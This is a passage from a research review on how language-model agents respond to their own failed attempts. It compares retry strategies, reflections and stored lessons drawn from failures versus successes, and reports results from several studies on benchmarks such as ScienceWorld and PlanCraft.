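With so few tasks, some of these differences could be due to chance. The ban clearly reduced exact repeats, and the clean retry clearly increased them. The description reduced them by 14 percentage points, but the 95% interval ranges from a 32-point reduction to a 2-point increase.

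None of the changes that most reduced repetition helped the agent solve more tasks. The instruction raised the success rate by 17 points (interval 4 to 33), although it had no clear effect on repetition. Gumaan suggests that the instruction may have made the model more careful in general, but didn't test this.

One task shows why a ban on repetition may not help. The model had to save a converted distance to a file, and with the usual log it wrote the same invalid call five times. With the ban, it kept the invalid call and added pieces of the error message as an extra argument. The attempts were no longer identical, but they all failed. Across the runs, 18% of the model's actions were also ordinary sentences where the program expected a tool call, and no change to the log fixes that.

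The ban also gives a rough idea of how much repetition is due to copying. When the log contained only descriptions, the ban still blocked a call at about half as many steps as with the usual log. The model can't have copied those calls from the log, which no longer contained them, so it must have worked out the same wrong call again from the same goal and list of tools.

### Clearing the context before a retry

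The clean retry, which restores the prompt that led to the mistake, multiplied exact repeats by 2.6. Yet *Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) recommends deleting the failure. The paper studies context contamination, the harm that a failed attempt left in the prompt does to later attempts. According to Gumaan, Yang fitted a model to agents' results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and estimated that the error rate was 7.1 times as high with the failed attempt in the context as without it. Anyone who assumed that retries were independent would overestimate the chance of success within three attempts by 17.4 percentage points.

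Yang's error rate counts any failed retry, while Gumaan's repeat rate counts only retries that reproduce an earlier failure. A retry that avoids the first mistake but fails because of a new one therefore counts only toward Yang's error rate.

The decoding method also matters. If the model samples its answers at random, a clean retry may turn out differently, so Yang's advice could be right for sampling and wrong for greedy decoding. Gumaan makes the same reservation about his own result. Kwon and colleagues, however, sampled their programs and got better results with a record of earlier attempts than with fresh attempts. Their records could include good programs as well as bad ones, so their finding doesn't refute Yang's claim about failures.

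Gumaan concludes that the prompt should change after a failure, but not by adding the failed action to it. Anthropic's advice to start again with a better prompt meets both conditions.

### The same remedies in games

In Gumaan's games, the description again removed 76% of the increase on average, reducing it from 1.61 to 0.39 nats over eight models. But it was less reliable there. For Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, the failed move was more likely after the description than after the usual record. These two models tend to give a move lower probability when it is already in the prompt, and the description lost that effect by leaving the failed move out.

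The description's effect also depended on how likely the model already was to make the mistake. For moves with a probability below 1%, the description reduced greedy repetition of the failed move from 22% of cases to none. For moves with a probability above 30%, the model repeated the move more often after the description (60%) than after the usual record (38%).

When an agent plays freely, it mostly makes mistakes it was already likely to make, and the description did not help with these. Gumaan had two models play the three games, with eight episodes per game for each version of the log. On average, 72% of failed moves repeated an earlier failed move with the usual log, 71% with an instruction not to repeat, 75% with the description and 94% with a clean retry. The decoder ban reduced exact repeats to 3%, but the share of illegal moves fell only from 81% to 79% because the models replaced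 one illegal move with another.

Qwen2.5-0.5B's games of Othello are an extreme case. All its moves were illegal, whether it was given the usual log of failed moves, a description of them or a clean retry. But only 1% of its failed moves repeated an earlier one with the usual log, compared with 86% with descriptions and 98% with clean retries. The model evidently used the log to try different squares, whereas a model imitating the log would have repeated the failed moves.

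### Reflections and written reasoning

A language model can describe a failure more usefully than a fixed error note can. In Reflexion (2023), the best-known method of this kind, Shinn and colleagues had an agent write a reflection on its attempts and read it before trying again. In their replay experiment, Kwon and colleagues tested a version of this in which the model read the ten earlier programs for a problem and wrote a short note on what was going wrong and what a better attempt should change. In another version, the model saw the programs and their rewards as usual but wrote a short thought before its answer.

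The table gives the shares of new programs that matched any of the ten earlier programs, the worst of them, and the best of them.

| Prompt | Any of the ten | Worst attempt | Best attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier attempts | 16.3% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Attempts with true rewards | 30.5% | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| Reflection only | about 12% | 0.5% | 1.9% |
| Reflection and attempts | about 18% | 1.4% | 3.0% |
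| Attempts with true rewards, reasoning before the answer | about 28% | 1.3% | 5.7% |

When given only the reflection, the model matched its earlier programs less often than when given no record. Imitation can explain why the model didn't copy, since there were no programs to copy, but the drop below the no-record rate suggests that it followed the reflection's advice to do something different.

The result for reflections and attempts together is harder to explain that way. All ten programs were in the prompt, yet the model matched them only slightly more often than chance. Neither zero rewards nor an instruction to try a different direction had brought the match rate nearly as low. A reflection may work better than the instruction because it gives the model a specific change to make.

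However, the model still copied. With the reflection present, adding the worst program to the prompt raised that program's log-probability by 0.44 nats per token, compared with 0.36 when the prompt had the attempts and their rewards but no reflection. The reflection probably made all ten programs less likely, and copying then raised the probability of each one from that lower level.

When the model reasoned before answering, it matched its earlier programs almost as often as it did without reasoning, but it chose better ones. It repeated the best program more than four times as often as the worst, compared with 1.2 times without reasoning. This fits Monea and colleagues' conjecture that models can use their errors only when they reason about them explicitly.

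The evidence for the conjecture is thin. The worst program's rate fell from 2.5% to 1.3%, but with 500 sampled programs per condition, that is a difference of about six programs. The worst program was still more likely to appear than with no record. Kwon and colleagues did not test reasoning together with false rewards, so the model may have recognised the bad program from its code without using the reward. Cheng and colleagues' reasoning models lost accuracy after seeing wrong drafts even when told to check them, so reasoning about a failure is not always enough.

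Less copying didn't improve results either. In ScienceWorld, Kwon and colleagues found that reflections led to similar scores as raw attempts with true rewards.

One experiment with a larger model found both less repetition and more success. *MemArbiter* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) divided an agent's history into short items and sorted them into goals, current state, constraints, past attempts and facts about the environment. The agent saw the most relevant items in full and others in condensed form. On simulated household tasks, the agent, using Qwen3.6-27B, repeated failed actions less and solved 82.8% of tasks. The better of two agents that kept parts of the raw history within the same 500-token limit solved 61.9%. Because the method reorganises the whole history, the improvement may have little to do with how it treats failures.

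### Lessons drawn from failures alone

Many agents store written lessons and use them on new tasks. Earlier versions of this idea include Zhang and colleagues' (2024) work on learning principles from mistakes. Better performance with written lessons doesn't show that failures are useful, because most of these systems also learn from successes, and the model that writes a lesson may add knowledge it already had.

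*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tests what failures contribute by keeping the same writer and changing only which attempts it sees. DeepSeek-V4-Flash both performed the tasks and wrote the lessons. It first attempted 50 training tasks without any memory, then wrote up to three lessons from each attempt, each stating what to do and when. The researchers built memories from successful attempts, failed attempts or both, and tested them on new tasks in ScienceWorld and PlanCraft, a simulation of crafting items in Minecraft.

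Lessons from failures alone gave better scores than lessons from successes alone, which is the reverse of the usual asymmetry. Lessons from both gave the best scores. The same model wrote all the lessons, so a more knowledgeable writer can't explain the difference.

The agent's ability may explain the reversal, because a failure carries more information than a success when success is more likely. Without memory, this agent solved 72% of the PlanCraft tasks with items seen in training and 56% of those with new items, and averaged 84 out of 100 on ScienceWorld. Failures were probably rarer in training too, which would mean that the failure-only memory did better with fewer lessons.

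The experiment doesn't include a memory of advice that the model wrote without seeing any attempts, so it can't show how much of the total benefit came from what the model already knew. That contribution can be large. In *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026), GPT-5.5 wrote correct rules for 30 tasks involving everyday apps, which raised the success rate of a weaker model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, from 23% to 40%. GPT-5.5 wrote the rules before the evaluation, so they can't have come from Qwen's failures during it.

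Wang and colleagues also compared guidance drawn from failures with guidance drawn from successes, and their results favour successes. Their agent stores its raw attempts and, for each new task, can have a model write temporary guidance from the most similar ones. The guidance takes one of three forms:

- patterns of action from successful attempts
- a general strategy from successful attempts
- warnings from up to five failed attempts, with one successful attempt for contrast if the memory has one

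In an example the researchers made up, an agent fails to heat a tomato because it isn't holding the tomato. The resulting warning tells the agent not to heat an object it isn't holding, and to pick it up first.

Wang and colleagues tested Qwen3-Coder-Next with one form of guidance at a time on two benchmarks. Strategies worked best for household tasks and patterns of action worked best for online shopping, so warnings were not the best form on either. In the full system, a program chooses between the three forms and the raw attempts according to how well each has worked on similar tasks. It chose warnings for 14% to 29% of tasks, depending on the model and benchmark. The average was about 21%, compared with 25% if the four options were chosen equally often.

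The two studies used different tasks and models, and they worded their lessons differently. Wang and colleagues asked for warnings about what not to do, while Lee and colleagues asked for lessons about what to do, even when the attempt had failed. Following a positive instruction may be easier for a model than avoiding a named action, but no one has tested this by wording the same lessons both ways.

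### Errors that written lessons carry forward

A written lesson can be wrong, and if it is stored, it can mislead an agent long after the attempt that produced it. Wang and colleagues tested how keeping lessons affects an agent's performance. They used three models on three benchmarks (household tasks, online shopping and ScienceWorld), with ten rounds of 50 training tasks. The table gives the average success rate on new tasks after the last round.

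| What the agent keeps | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Raw attempts | 53.5% |
| Written rules and summaries | 49.0% |
| Raw attempts and written rules | 49.3% |
| Raw attempts, with temporary guidance for each task | 59.9% |

Rewriting the attempts as guidance helped when the agent discarded the guidance after one task, but not when the agent stored it. The researchers also changed only this feature in their own system, and the system performed worse with stored guidance in all four comparisons. On household tasks, storing the guidance reduced the success rate from 54.7% to 26.7% for Llama-4-Scout and from 96.0% to 92.7% for Qwen3-Coder-Next.

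Wang and colleagues suggest that one wrong rule can lead to others. An agent follows the rule in its next attempt, and the model then derives a new rule containing the same error from that attempt. Deleting the original rule would not remove the attempts it influenced or the rules derived from them.

Their evidence for this cycle is only a correlation. They flagged a rule if the agent's success rate was at least five percentage points lower on tasks where it had seen the rule. In most of the six settings, when an attempt was made with a flagged rule in the prompt, the rules derived from it were more likely to be flagged too, by up to 55 points. Difficult tasks could produce the same pattern, since an agent does badly on them whatever rules it has.

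Wrong rules did little immediate harm when the researchers supplied them deliberately. On the 30 app tasks, the agent succeeded 20% of the time with incorrect rules from GPT-5.5 and 23% with no rules, a difference of about one task. Checking the rules doesn't make them safe to keep. When GPT-5.5 screened each new rule before the agent stored it, the success rate on the shopping tasks rose from 38.7% to 46.0% with a memory made only of rules. But permanently adding the screened rules to the system with temporary guidance lowered its success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%. This suggests that even a reasonable rule can mislead an agent on a task it doesn't fit.

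Lee and colleagues looked for such cases by collecting 355 failures, under five kinds of memory, on tasks that the agent had solved in all three runs without memory. A language model compared the runs and attributed 52% of the failures to a lesson the agent had followed. Most often the lesson was wrong, but in other cases the agent had applied a valid lesson to the wrong situation, misused it or overlooked a better one.

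Successful attempts can also produce wrong lessons. Two of the memory methods in this experiment, ExpeL and AWM, learned only from successes. ExpeL writes free-form rules, and wrong rules were behind 31 of its 101 failures. One rule was to end a household task as soon as an object was next to a lit lamp, although the attempt it was drawn from contradicted it. AWM turns successful attempts into reusable procedures, and wrong procedures were behind only 2 of its 68 failures. A procedure stays closer to the actions that worked, while writing a general rule requires guessing why they worked.

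Drawing a lesson from a failed attempt probably takes more guesswork than drawing one from a success. The actions in a successful attempt were together enough to complete the task, but any action in a long failed attempt could have caused the failure. In PlanCraft, a lesson from a failed attempt wrongly ruled out a crafting procedure that works, and an agent that had only the lessons followed that lesson and failed.

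Lee and colleagues compared successes and failures as sources of lessons for an agent. When its lessons came only from failures, the agent was most likely to fail tasks it could normally solve, failing 9.3% of them in PlanCraft and 9.4% in ScienceWorld. Some of this is ordinary variation, since the agent failed an average of 9.7% of such tasks across all the benchmarks when the researchers reran it without memory.

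Giving the agent access to the original attempts reduced the two rates to 7.1% and 8.9%. In this version, each lesson links to a summary of the attempt it came from and to the full record, and the prompt includes an instruction to consult them when a lesson comes from a failure or conflicts with another. In the crafting example, the agent opened a successful attempt in which the procedure had worked, then completed the task. Across all benchmarks, access to the attempts raised the average score from 87.0 to 90.2.

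This agent could therefore read the raw text of a failure, and on balance that access helped. The conditions were very different from those in Gumaan's experiments, where a small model had the failed call in its prompt and wrote its next action immediately. Here a much more capable model reasoned at length and opened a failed attempt only when it had a reason to check it.
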